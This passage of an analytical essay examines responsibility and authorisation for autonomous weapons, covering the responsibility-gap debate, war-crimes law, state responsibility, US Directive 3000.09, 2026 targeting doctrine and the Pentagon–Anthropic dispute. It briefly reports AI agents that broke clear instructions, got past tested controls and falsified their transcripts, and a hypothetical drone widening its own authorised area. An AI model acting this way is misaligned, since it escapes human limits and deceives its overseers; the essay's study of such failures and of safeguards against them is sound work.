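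The Hugging Face agents had a clear instruction, could restate it accurately and still broke it. Rules of engagement written only in a model's prompt would therefore be a weak safeguard. The most important limits should be in a separate component that the model cannot alter, such as Arkin's governor running on its own computer. That component would also need hostile testing, since the agents got past controls that OpenAI had tested and believed to be secure.

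A swarm would also need a way to tell a commander's approval from another drone's. The agents on the message board had a similar problem when one accidentally impersonated another. They began to sign messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents announced keys, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Even a valid signature showed only that a message came from the holder of a particular key, not that the sender had authority to approve an attack. In a swarm, the component that releases the missile would have to check the signature every time and accept approval only under a key that a human commander holds.

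## Who is responsible when force goes beyond what anyone authorised?

A signed approval shows which commander allowed an attack, but there is no such record for an attack that no one allowed. Suppose that during a war an army sends an armed drone to patrol a river valley. The drone has standing permission to attack rocket launchers inside an assigned area until 18:00, and an operator can veto any shot. Its software learns where launchers tend to be hidden and adjusts the search. At 16:20 the software extends the search 3 km beyond the assigned area. At 16:24 the drone fires at a lorry whose load of irrigation pipes looks like launch tubes, and kills four farm workers.

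Responsibility for these deaths could mean moral blame, criminal guilt or a duty to pay compensation. Each has its own conditions, so a court may be unable to convict anyone even when several people deserve blame.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that nobody may be to blame for deaths like these. Their argument runs as follows:

1. People are to blame for a death only if they could control or foresee what caused it.
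2. The commander could do neither, and nor could the programmers, because the drone learned its new behaviour in use.
3. Nobody can sensibly blame the drone.
4. Therefore nobody is to blame.

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He holds that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. Operators of an ordinary machine can meet these conditions because its manual describes what it will do. Operators who follow the manual accept responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes. But nobody can describe in a manual what a machine will learn later.

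Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and records how difficult each stretch was. It then misjudges some similar-looking ground and falls into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there, the programmer's method was sound, and the data that led to the mistake came from Mars. Some machines also learn by trial and error, so their mistakes are part of how they work, and more careful programming would not remove them.

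Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, applied the argument to weapons. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender, without any targeting error or confusion in its orders. Sparrow excuses the programmers if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, or if it made choices they could not predict. He compares them to parents whose children have left home. A commander is responsible for artillery shells that land off target, but Sparrow thinks this does not extend to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence its choice without determining it. He also argues that punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer.

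Sparrow then adds the moral premise that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, because an army that kills without such accountability treats its enemies like vermin. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, which is a much stronger claim than saying courts would struggle to convict anyone.

### Does anyone escape blame?

To blame the commander for a death, it seems enough that she could foresee the drone attacking civilians outside its area, even if she could not foresee that it would fire at this lorry at 16:24. If blame required foreseeing such details, no artillery officer would ever be to blame for a stray shell.

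Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend this broader view with the example of a learner driver. Someone who gives a learner the car keys and then doesn't supervise them is negligent, even if the learner is nearly competent. Adults who arm child soldiers are likewise responsible for the killings that follow. Matthias similarly concedes in a footnote that if a lift learns badly and leaves an executive stranded, the manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

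The claim that nobody could foresee the attack also depends on whose decision is in question. Suppose tests show that the drone leaves its area on one flight in 500, and the army plans 1,000 flights. The commander of a single flight can reasonably expect no trouble. But the chance of at least one crossing in the whole campaign is:

1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Whoever approved all 1,000 flights should therefore have expected a crossing, even if they could not predict which flight would cross. The gap argument is weaker when applied to senior officials than to the people nearest to the attack.

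If nobody tested the drone, not knowing how it would behave is itself a fault. A commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot judge in advance whether its use is lawful, which the ICRC requires her to do. On this view, she breaches her duty by using the drone, even if it happens to hit only launchers. In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) likewise hold that the people who program a weapon and decide when to launch it are responsible, even when no human controlled the engagement.

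These replies are convincing when somebody was careless, but less so if the army tested the drone for 20,000 flights without a single crossing and the commander had good reason to trust it. Simpson and Müller compare this case to a bridge, which engineers build to a *tolerance level*, the degree of reliability it ought to have given its costs, its benefits and the risks it imposes on people. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a bridge that met that level, the deaths may be nobody's fault. A weapon can leave a similar "blameworthiness gap". Somebody may still be responsible without being blameworthy, like a company that sells a useful malaria drug knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate.

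The comparison needs care because the farm workers gain nothing from the drone and never agreed to the risk. Simpson and Müller accept this and make fairness to the people who bear the risk the main test of whether an army may use such a weapon. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. A drone that changes its own search rules in flight is the best candidate for such a weapon, since tests of the software it had at launch may not apply to the software it is running when it fires. This is another reason to forbid such learning during missions.

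The premise that nobody can blame the machine is harder to dispute. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the resulting problem the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. But even if a robot did deserve punishment, that would not excuse the people who sent it, just as a soldier's guilt does not excuse the officer who gave him an unlawful order.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. This fits the drone, whose attack may result from a weak test, a vague briefing and a slow operator. But each person's share could be too small for anyone to act on. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, instead propose a "blank check" under which one person of high standing accepts responsibility in advance. Blaming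 that person for something no one could have prevented would be unfair, even if they had consented. The arrangement could still help, because a general who had to sign would probably ask for better tests before any flight.

### Why is criminal law harder to apply?

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to direct an attack against civilians "intentionally". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions uses "wilfully" and also requires that the attack cause death or serious injury. Whether the drone's commander committed a war crime therefore depends largely on what she was thinking when she launched it.

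| Commander's state of mind | Legal term | Enough for a war crime? |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the drone to kill farm workers | Intent | Yes |
| Wants to hit only launchers, but knows the drone will kill farm workers too | Knowledge | Probably, depending on the crime charged |
| Sees a real risk to farm workers and accepts it | Recklessness, or the similar *dolus eventualis* | Disputed |
| Never thinks of farm workers, though a careful officer would | Negligence | Generally no |

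Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires both intent and knowledge. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the International Criminal Court's *Katanga* case confirmed that accepting a risk is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, interpreted "wilfully" more broadly to include recklessness but not negligence. A commander who acted recklessly could therefore be convicted under the tribunal's standard but acquitted under Article 30.

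The Asser Institute's *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article in which the legal scholar Marta Bo finds that even lower standards such as recklessness would fail in most cases where people and machines work together, because autonomy changes what the people involved know and perceive. The drone's commander may look at a map with a clear boundary and never think about what lies beyond it. A prosecutor could then prove that she was careless, but not that she saw the risk and accepted it.

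Schmitt and Thurnher write more confidently that an operator who uses a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants, where the two are mixed, has committed the war crime of indiscriminate attack. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find the law much less settled. Neither treaty defines a specific war crime of indiscriminate attack or makes failing to take precautions a crime in itself. The conduct Schmitt and Thurnher describe is clearly unlawful, but a prosecutor would still have to fit it to a defined crime.

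The operator raises a different problem. He didn't launch the drone and may only have failed to stop it, so the question is whether he can be guilty for doing nothing. The Asser Institute's *New publication failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. According to Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), it seems that a person can commit a crime by omission only if the crime requires a result. That favours prosecution under the Protocol, which requires death or injury, over the Rome Statute, which punishes directing the attack whether or not anyone dies. But under the Protocol a prosecutor must prove that the operator's inaction led to the deaths.

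Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is criminally responsible if she knew or should have known about subordinates' war crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" can cover negligence, but the doctrine still requires a crime by a subordinate, and a drone cannot commit one. If the programmer and operator are innocent, the commander is not liable under this doctrine. But if a programmer deliberately removed the boundary so that the drone would attack villages, Schmitt and Thurnher would hold responsible any superior who should have known and did nothing.

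An officer may be guilty of another offence even if prosecutors can't prove a war crime. Under US military law, for example, dereliction of duty includes neglect as well as deliberate failure, so a court-martial could convict an officer for carelessness.

### The state and Article 7

A state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaches its international obligations. Lawyers don't also have to prove that anyone had a guilty mind, unless the rule the state broke requires one. This test comes from articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles aren't binding, but Bo and colleagues report that lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary law, which applies to every state.

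Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs, such as its armed forces, do in their official capacity, even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. If a soldier on patrol fires beyond his assigned area against orders, his state is still responsible for the shot.

When a drone uses force that nobody authorised, the responsible state organ is probably the unit that fielded it. On this reading, the unit's conduct includes launching the drone, supervising it and failing to stop it, and the shot is an effect of that conduct, like the path of a shell. A body is normally a state organ because the state's own law gives it that status, and armies treat drones as equipment rather than soldiers. Bo and colleagues also stress that states act through people, so human acts and omissions trigger a state's responsibility. The law doesn't define what kind of human conduct is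 necessary, which leaves some room for argument.

On this reading, Article 7 matters less than it first appears. The drone exceeded its limits, but the unit may have followed its orders exactly, in which case the ordinary rule for state organs is enough. Article 7 would matter if the operator had disobeyed orders by switching off the boundary.

Either way, the state can't disown the attack by saying that the drone acted alone. It can still deny that it broke the law, because an attack that kills civilians by accident is not automatically unlawful. Bo and colleagues report that lawyers have yet to settle which unintended harm from autonomous weapons counts as a breach. If the drone were an organ of the state, the farm workers' side could argue that the state had attacked a civilian lorry. The workers' side must instead show that the unit launched or supervised the drone without proper care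 if the unit is the organ.

The state might also argue that the software's change was an unforeseen event beyond its control. Article 23 allows a defence of *force majeure* when such an event makes it materially impossible to obey the law. But the defence fails if the state assumed the risk, as it arguably does when its army fields software designed to change its own search.

Other breaches may be easier to identify, such as skipping a legal review or failing to instruct the troops. Yet Bo and colleagues note that other states rarely bring claims over these breaches unless someone has been harmed, and that governments don't have to publish their reviews. Victims' families usually depend on their own government to bring an international claim. States sometimes pay without accepting legal responsibility, as the United States did after the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner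 in 1988, killing 290 people.

### Who answers for the patrol drone?

Suppose investigators find that the message "search area updated" appeared on the operator's screen at 16:20, four minutes before the shot. If he was watching one drone, had a working link and saw the new boundary on his map, he should have stopped it. If he was supervising six drones and the message looked like dozens of routine ones, much of the fault lies with whoever designed the screen or assigned him six drones. If the link was down, he could do nothing after 16:20.

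The commander's responsibility depends on what she knew before launch. If she was told in the briefing that the drone could extend its own search, she should have checked the ground outside the assigned area for villages and farm traffic. If she read in the manual that the boundary was fixed, she could reasonably rely on that, but not after crossings had been reported on two earlier flights. Bo and colleagues describe a dispute over whether one commander must answer for all the legal judgements in an attack or whether the chain of command shares that duty. In either case, she needs accurate information from the people who tested the drone to make a good judgement.

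The official who approved the weapon may have had better information than anyone in the field. Approving it despite test reports that showed it exceeding its authorised limits would be a serious failure, especially if the official withheld the results from commanders. A war crimes conviction would still be unlikely. Schmitt and Thurnher limit liability to those who knowingly use a system and their responsible superiors, while Bo and colleagues leave open when people involved in design and acquisition could count as participants in a crime. Dismissal or military discipline is more likely.

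Schmitt and Thurnher would also exclude the drone's designers from liability for war crimes, unless they built it to commit one. That exception seems too narrow, because it leaves out an engineer who supplies a feature knowing that an army will use it to attack civilians. The Rome Statute also covers people who assist a crime by providing the means. An honest programming error is a matter for civil law.

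Two US court decisions limit civil claims against manufacturers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military contractors from design-defect claims when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers it knew about that the government did not. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed claims by relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner against companies that helped build Aegis, because US law protects combat activities from such claims. If the drone's maker hid test crossings from the army, *Boyle* would no longer protect it, but *Koohi* still might.

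A state isn't automatically responsible for a private firm's mistakes. Bo and colleagues explain that it is responsible if the firm acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. The state may also be responsible for failing to review what it bought. The farm workers' government doesn't have to decide which individual was most at fault if it can show that the army broke the law.

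Each finding needs different evidence.

| Finding | Records that could support it |
|---|---|
| The operator could have stopped the attack | The video and alerts on his screen, link quality, and his commands from 16:20 to 16:24 |
| The commander should have expected a crossing | Her order and map, the briefing, the manual, and reports from earlier flights |
| The official approved a known danger | All test results, including failures, with the software version and the advice from testers |
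| The manufacturer caused or concealed the fault | The contract specification, design and training records, updates, and warnings to the army |
| The state broke the law | The drone's position, the evidence on civilians nearby, the precautions taken, and any legal review |

One entry in the drone's log, recording the boundary change, would affect nearly all these findings. It should give the old and new boundaries, when the change happened, what triggered it, and who, if anyone, approved it. Without it, investigators could not tell whether the software moved the boundary or the commander entered the wrong coordinates.

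Bo and colleagues warn that the "black box" nature of some AI makes it hard to establish why a system acted. A log might show that the software rated the lorry as 91% likely to be a launcher without showing that the pipes caused the mistake. That would make the drone harder to fix, but much of the inquiry concerns what people knew and did, which ordinary records can show.

A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, proposes such a record for reviews of strikes that AI recommended. The record would include the model used, the confidence attached to its recommendation, the checks people made and any doubts about the model's training data. The article deals with software that advises a commander, so a record for the patrol drone would also need to include the boundary and the state of the link.

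Preserving the evidence may be harder than collecting it. A drone that dives into its target destroys its recorder, and jamming can stop it from transmitting a copy. The army should therefore store the order, map and software version before take-off, and the drone should send its log in short pieces during the flight. The software must not be able to edit that log, given that OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts. The unit under investigation shouldn't hold the only copy, because its members may have the most to lose from what the log shows.

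## Who decides, within a state, that a machine may be given permission to fire?

Someone had to approve the patrol drone before any commander could launch it. In the United States, some of the Pentagon's most senior officials decide whether US forces may have such a weapon, unless it is exempt. A commander also needs permission to use it against a particular enemy, which comes down the chain of command through the rules of engagement.

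The Department of Defense sets out the approval process in Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The launcher-hunting drone shows how it works.

### Which weapons need senior review?

Suppose the Army wants to buy the drone. The directive covers it, because it applies to armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

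The Army then has to decide whether the drone is exempt from the review as a semi-autonomous, defensive or non-lethal weapon. It is exempt if it can attack only launchers an operator has picked, but it needs the review if it searches a square for anything that fits its target profile.

The Army largely decides for itself whether a weapon is exempt. The directive says Pentagon acquisition guidance must require a written record of the reasons for an exemption, before development and again before fielding, but it does not require a senior official to sign that record. A working group from the policy, engineering, legal, testing and Joint Staff offices advises services on request. A service in a hurry therefore has a reason to describe its weapon as semi-autonomous, and the description is hard to disprove because the category depends on intended use.

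### Two reviews

The senior review has two stages, one before formal development and one before fielding. Formal development begins at an acquisition step called Milestone B for a major programme, and after the preliminary design review for other programmes. Earlier research needs no senior approval. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, which excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so the Army could fly prototypes over a range for years with only the first approval.

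| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations show that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
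| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or else stops or gets operator input | Not listed separately |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Later changes | Not listed | Monitoring is in place for changes in the environment, the data and the weapon's use |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

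All three officials at each stage have to approve the weapon, so any one of them can stop it. Two are civilians, and the third is the second-highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces.

The check on time and area appears only in the first list. The directive's general policy requires testing to give confidence that a weapon keeps to such limits, but the officials who approve fielding do not have to verify this separately. For the launcher-hunting drone, the check matters more at fielding than earlier, because the finished software may be able to move a boundary that was fixed in the design.

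### The waiver

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, to waive the review. The engineering chief can therefore ask for a waiver if the policy chief refuses to approve the drone. The directive does not define urgent military need, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to publish it.

The waiver covers the senior review and approval, but not the design requirement on human judgement, the general testing rules or the armed services' duty to obtain a legal review, which are in other parts of the directive. A weapon with a waiver must still meet most of the same standards, but senior officials no longer have to check that it does. That may be an acceptable trade-off when troops face a new threat and a tested weapon is ready. It would be a poor way to approve a drone that learns during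 its missions, because the drone's behaviour is what most needs checking.

### What does "appropriate levels of human judgment" require?

Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons be designed to allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over ...", but it does not define that phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgement depends on where and how forces use the weapon. It also depends on the time available, the weapon's function and the ways it might fail.

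The directive requires judgement about the use of force but not constant control of the weapon, so a commander can exercise that judgement before launch. Suppose a commander studies recent images of the whole square, then sends the drone over empty desert for 30 minutes. The decision at launch might be enough. If another commander sends the same drone over a town for six hours under the same directive, an appropriate level of judgement might mean that an operator approves each shot.

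A stricter rule, such as one requiring an operator to approve every shot, would be easier to check. But Aegis crews could not then use their automatic mode against a raid that leaves them a few seconds for each missile. A flexible standard avoids this problem, but two sets of officials could apply it to the same weapon and reach opposite answers. The directive also does not require officials to publish their reasons, so outsiders cannot learn what level they accepted.

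The word "allow" also means that the standard can be met even if a commander who could have exercised judgement launches the drone after only a glance at the map. A separate clause, on using weapons with appropriate care, has to cover that case. The Pentagon could make the standard firmer without making it rigid by publishing worked examples, as the directive already does for a "specific target group".

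Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by the news outlet NOTUS, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and its senior review exists for weapons that choose targets without an operator. The official may have been describing current practice. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, but the military could change that practice without changing the directive.

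### The April targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the text and reported on it in a story carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes a future shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

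These passages are in a new chapter on the future of targeting, so they show what planners expect but do not give any machine permission to fire today. Under current practice, no attack happens unless the officer acts. If AI initiates the action and the officer only monitors, the attack goes ahead unless the officer notices a mistake and steps in.

The pace of the war in Iran suggests how hard that could be. NOTUS cites reports that Anthropic's Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Ten officers on duty at any time could have spent about 14 minutes on each attack. Early in the war, US forces mistakenly struck an Iranian girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. NDTV reports that a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. An officer with 14 minutes could have caught a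 labelling error like this only if something showed that the label was old.

The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the Bloomberg story, adds that the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. A Pentagon official, asked about the new doctrine, told Bloomberg that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets". This describes current practice more clearly than anything in the directive, but it does not bind later officials.

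### The June memorandum and the missing directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Donald Trump issued on 5 June, set a deadline of 3 September for updating Directive 3000.09. No update appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules, including its exclusion of cyber systems. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so an outsider could not sue over the delay.

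The memorandum leaves open whether the human-judgement standard should stay. It directs the department to speed up adoption and remove unnecessary barriers, which could mean fewer reviews. It also requires AI systems to be "steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system whose operator can only stop an attack after it starts might meet that definition. Commanders remain accountable, and the memorandum defines the chain of command as a succession of *individuals*, which fits the view that a machine has no authority to give.

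It also orders a classified annex. The public may therefore see a new directive and still not know all the rules.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced on 30 September that the Pentagon would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The United States has 11 combatant commands. The newest, Space Command, dates from 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026).

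The new Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission is to build and sustain affordable uncrewed forces with the military services and industry. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the planners want the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027 and will send Trump a nominee for commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the planners wrote that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

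The published plans neither give this command the power to approve autonomous weapons nor change who may authorise an attack. But Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", and under Directive 3000.09 the services develop weapons, record why some are exempt from review and submit the rest. The command, whose job is to field drones quickly, might therefore be the first to decide whether its own drones need senior approval. An updated directive could give that decision to the working group instead.

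### The Senate's defence bill

Senators of both parties want to put some of the Pentagon's rules on AI into law. Only Congress could then repeal them, whereas a defence secretary can rewrite a directive. As of June 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill had not yet reached the floor. It would forbid the military to use AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and bar it from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety tests.

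The bill's clause on planning would extend the standard beyond weapons. Just Security points out that Directive 3000.09 does not clearly account for AI agents that plan and carry out a series of steps, and that autonomy may come to lie more in a network of systems than in any one weapon. An agent that picks 200 targets and passes them to semi-autonomous missiles could have more effect on who dies than the missiles' software. The bill would cover the agent but, like the directive, does not explain what human judgement would involve.

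Senator Ruben Gallego fears that taking people out of these decisions would make it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated in six months, which is a reason to keep technical detail out of a statute. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, is less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but he still thinks Congress should put the human role in decisions to use force into law. Such a law could avoid technical detail by specifying who must decide and leaving the testing methods to the Pentagon.

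### May the supplier limit the permission?

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over a limit that came from outside the government. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 and that September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

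In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put an "any lawful use" term in its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeal court's opinion, reports that on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. The company refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk. The department's information chief then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

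Anthropic's restriction was a contract term rather than a rule of engagement, so a commander who broke it would have breached a contract but not necessarily the law of war or any order. It also limited what users could do, not only what they were allowed to do, because the company trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Similarly, a missile crew can break a promise to the maker not to fire at night, but they cannot fire at night if the maker has built the missile not to launch in the dark.

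The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how the country fights, because they answer for the result, know the operation, and already have to give lawful orders. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also made a practical argument on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are what many defence contractors do. This is broader than the two limits Anthropic describes. A ban on weapons development would make Claude useless to a missile manufacturer, while a ban on lethal autonomous warfare would affect only some of its work.

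According to the California court's preliminary ruling, reposted as *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, Anthropic's position is that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. Its case rests on the supplier's knowledge, since a company that has tested a model may know its weaknesses better than the buyer does. The breaches in Anthropic's own evaluations later gave this argument some support. The government could buy a different model. Anthropic also argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its speech about AI safety.

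The two sides were closer on the weapons than their quarrel suggests. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want AI for weapons "that operate without human involvement", WFMD reports. They disagreed about whether a private company could make human involvement a binding condition. Parnell was describing what the department wanted at the time, and in its new doctrine two months later, the department foresaw a possible need for completely autonomous systems.

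The timing of a refusal may matter more than the limit itself. The commander can use other software if she knows before launch that the model will not assign targets to autonomous drones, but if it starts refusing after an update, during an attack on her base, people may die while her staff look for a replacement. A contract could reduce this risk by forbidding changes to the model without the customer's consent. Such a contract would not have ended the dispute, because the Pentagon objected to the limits even when it knew about them.

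### What have the courts decided?

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and the resulting cases have gone in opposite directions.

Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the department had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record in support of its actions "slim". Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no articulable basis for believing the company would sabotage its model, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

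On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which was made under a 2018 law on procurement security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to prevent uses that the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law is concerned with a supplier's actions, not its motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law covers.

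Her reading seems better suited to a law about supply chain security, because commanders can plan around a published refusal but can be surprised by a hidden flaw that a hostile state has planted. The majority answers that a company able to encode one restriction can later encode another without warning. That risk is real, but it applies to almost any supplier that updates its software. Anthropic makes a similar complaint, that the ruling could reach every government contractor.

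Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed it on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, but these cases do not show how often it lets such rulings stand.

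For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but the rest of the government may use Claude. Neither court decided whether a machine may have permission to kill. In practice, a supplier can refuse to sell for a purpose it rejects, though the Pentagon doesn't have to buy on those terms.

The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that, under future contracts, no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The rule would stop a company from shutting down a system during a battle because of a policy disagreement. It would also stop a company that found a dangerous fault from switching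 the system off on its own, so the military would need a way to receive the company's warning and act on it quickly.

### Britain

British policy also uses flexible wording. A Ministry of Defence policy statement of June 2022 did not rule out AI in weapons, but opposed AI-enabled weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle. Like the American standard, this does not require a person to approve every shot. "Involvement" could include work by designers and testers long before a war. The government had no definition of an autonomous weapon, and a House of Lords committee urged it in December 2023 to adopt one. Without a definition, it is hard to tell which weapons the policy excludes.

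That policy may be changing. One line in a Russian news report, 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, says the *Financial Times* had learned that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This is third-hand, and the line gives no detail of any review. "Choose" could mean that software recommends a target to an officer, that a missile picks one ship from a group, or that a drone searches a district for anything that fits its profile. Allowing software to recommend targets would change little, and the 2022 wording arguably already leaves room for the missile. Allowing the drone search would be a much larger step if the district contained civilians.

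### Which rules would catch a system that widened its own permission?

Suppose the launcher-hunting drone moves its boundary 2 km east at minute 20, without human approval, and destroys an enemy launcher there. France would refuse a weapon built to do this. The American and British rules address this case less directly.

| Rule | Would it catch the drone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Directive's limits on time and area | Yes, the drone must stop or obtain operator input | The drone's own software may have to enforce them |
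| Directive's senior review | Yes, if tests reveal the feature | An exemption or a waiver avoids the review |
| Directive's new review of modified weapons | Doubtful | It assumes that people submit the new version |
| April targeting doctrine | Only if the person monitoring notices in time | Monitoring needs a working link |
| June memorandum | In principle, since authority belongs to individuals | It sets no specific test |
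| Senate bill, as of June | Incident reporting might reveal it afterwards | It was not law |
| Anthropic's restriction | It would keep Claude out of such a weapon altogether | It does not bind other suppliers |
| British policy | Probably, if no human was involved in the change | It has no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon |

The limits on time and area are the most useful of these rules because they apply even when the target is a real enemy. The directive's rules on "unintended engagement" are less reliable here. The directive defines the term as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets of US operations. A launcher 2 km outside the square is still an enemy launcher, so an official could argue that the shot was intended in the broad sense, even though nobody had authorised it.

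Testing could reveal the problem earlier. The directive requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and its principles for AI call for the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Testers would have to look for changes to the boundary, because if they checked only whether the drone hit launchers, this flight would look like a success.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so a military version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face would not need the senior review. The law and any applicable rules of engagement would still bind the people who used it. The memorandum's ban on unapproved modification would not clearly cover an agent that rewrites its own instructions, because the ban concerns companies and adversaries.

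The updated directive could cover both cases by also requiring senior review of any system, including a cyber agent or planning software, that can change its own targets, area or time limits without human approval. Reviewers would then have to consider what the software can do as well as what its sponsors intend, and a service could not avoid this review by calling the system semi-autonomous.

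## What international limits are governments negotiating?

American, British and French policies each apply to one country's forces. For more than a decade, governments have discussed common limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that regulates particular weapons, including scattered mines, through separate protocols. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out, but the parties have not agreed on a protocol with specific prohibitions and restrictions.

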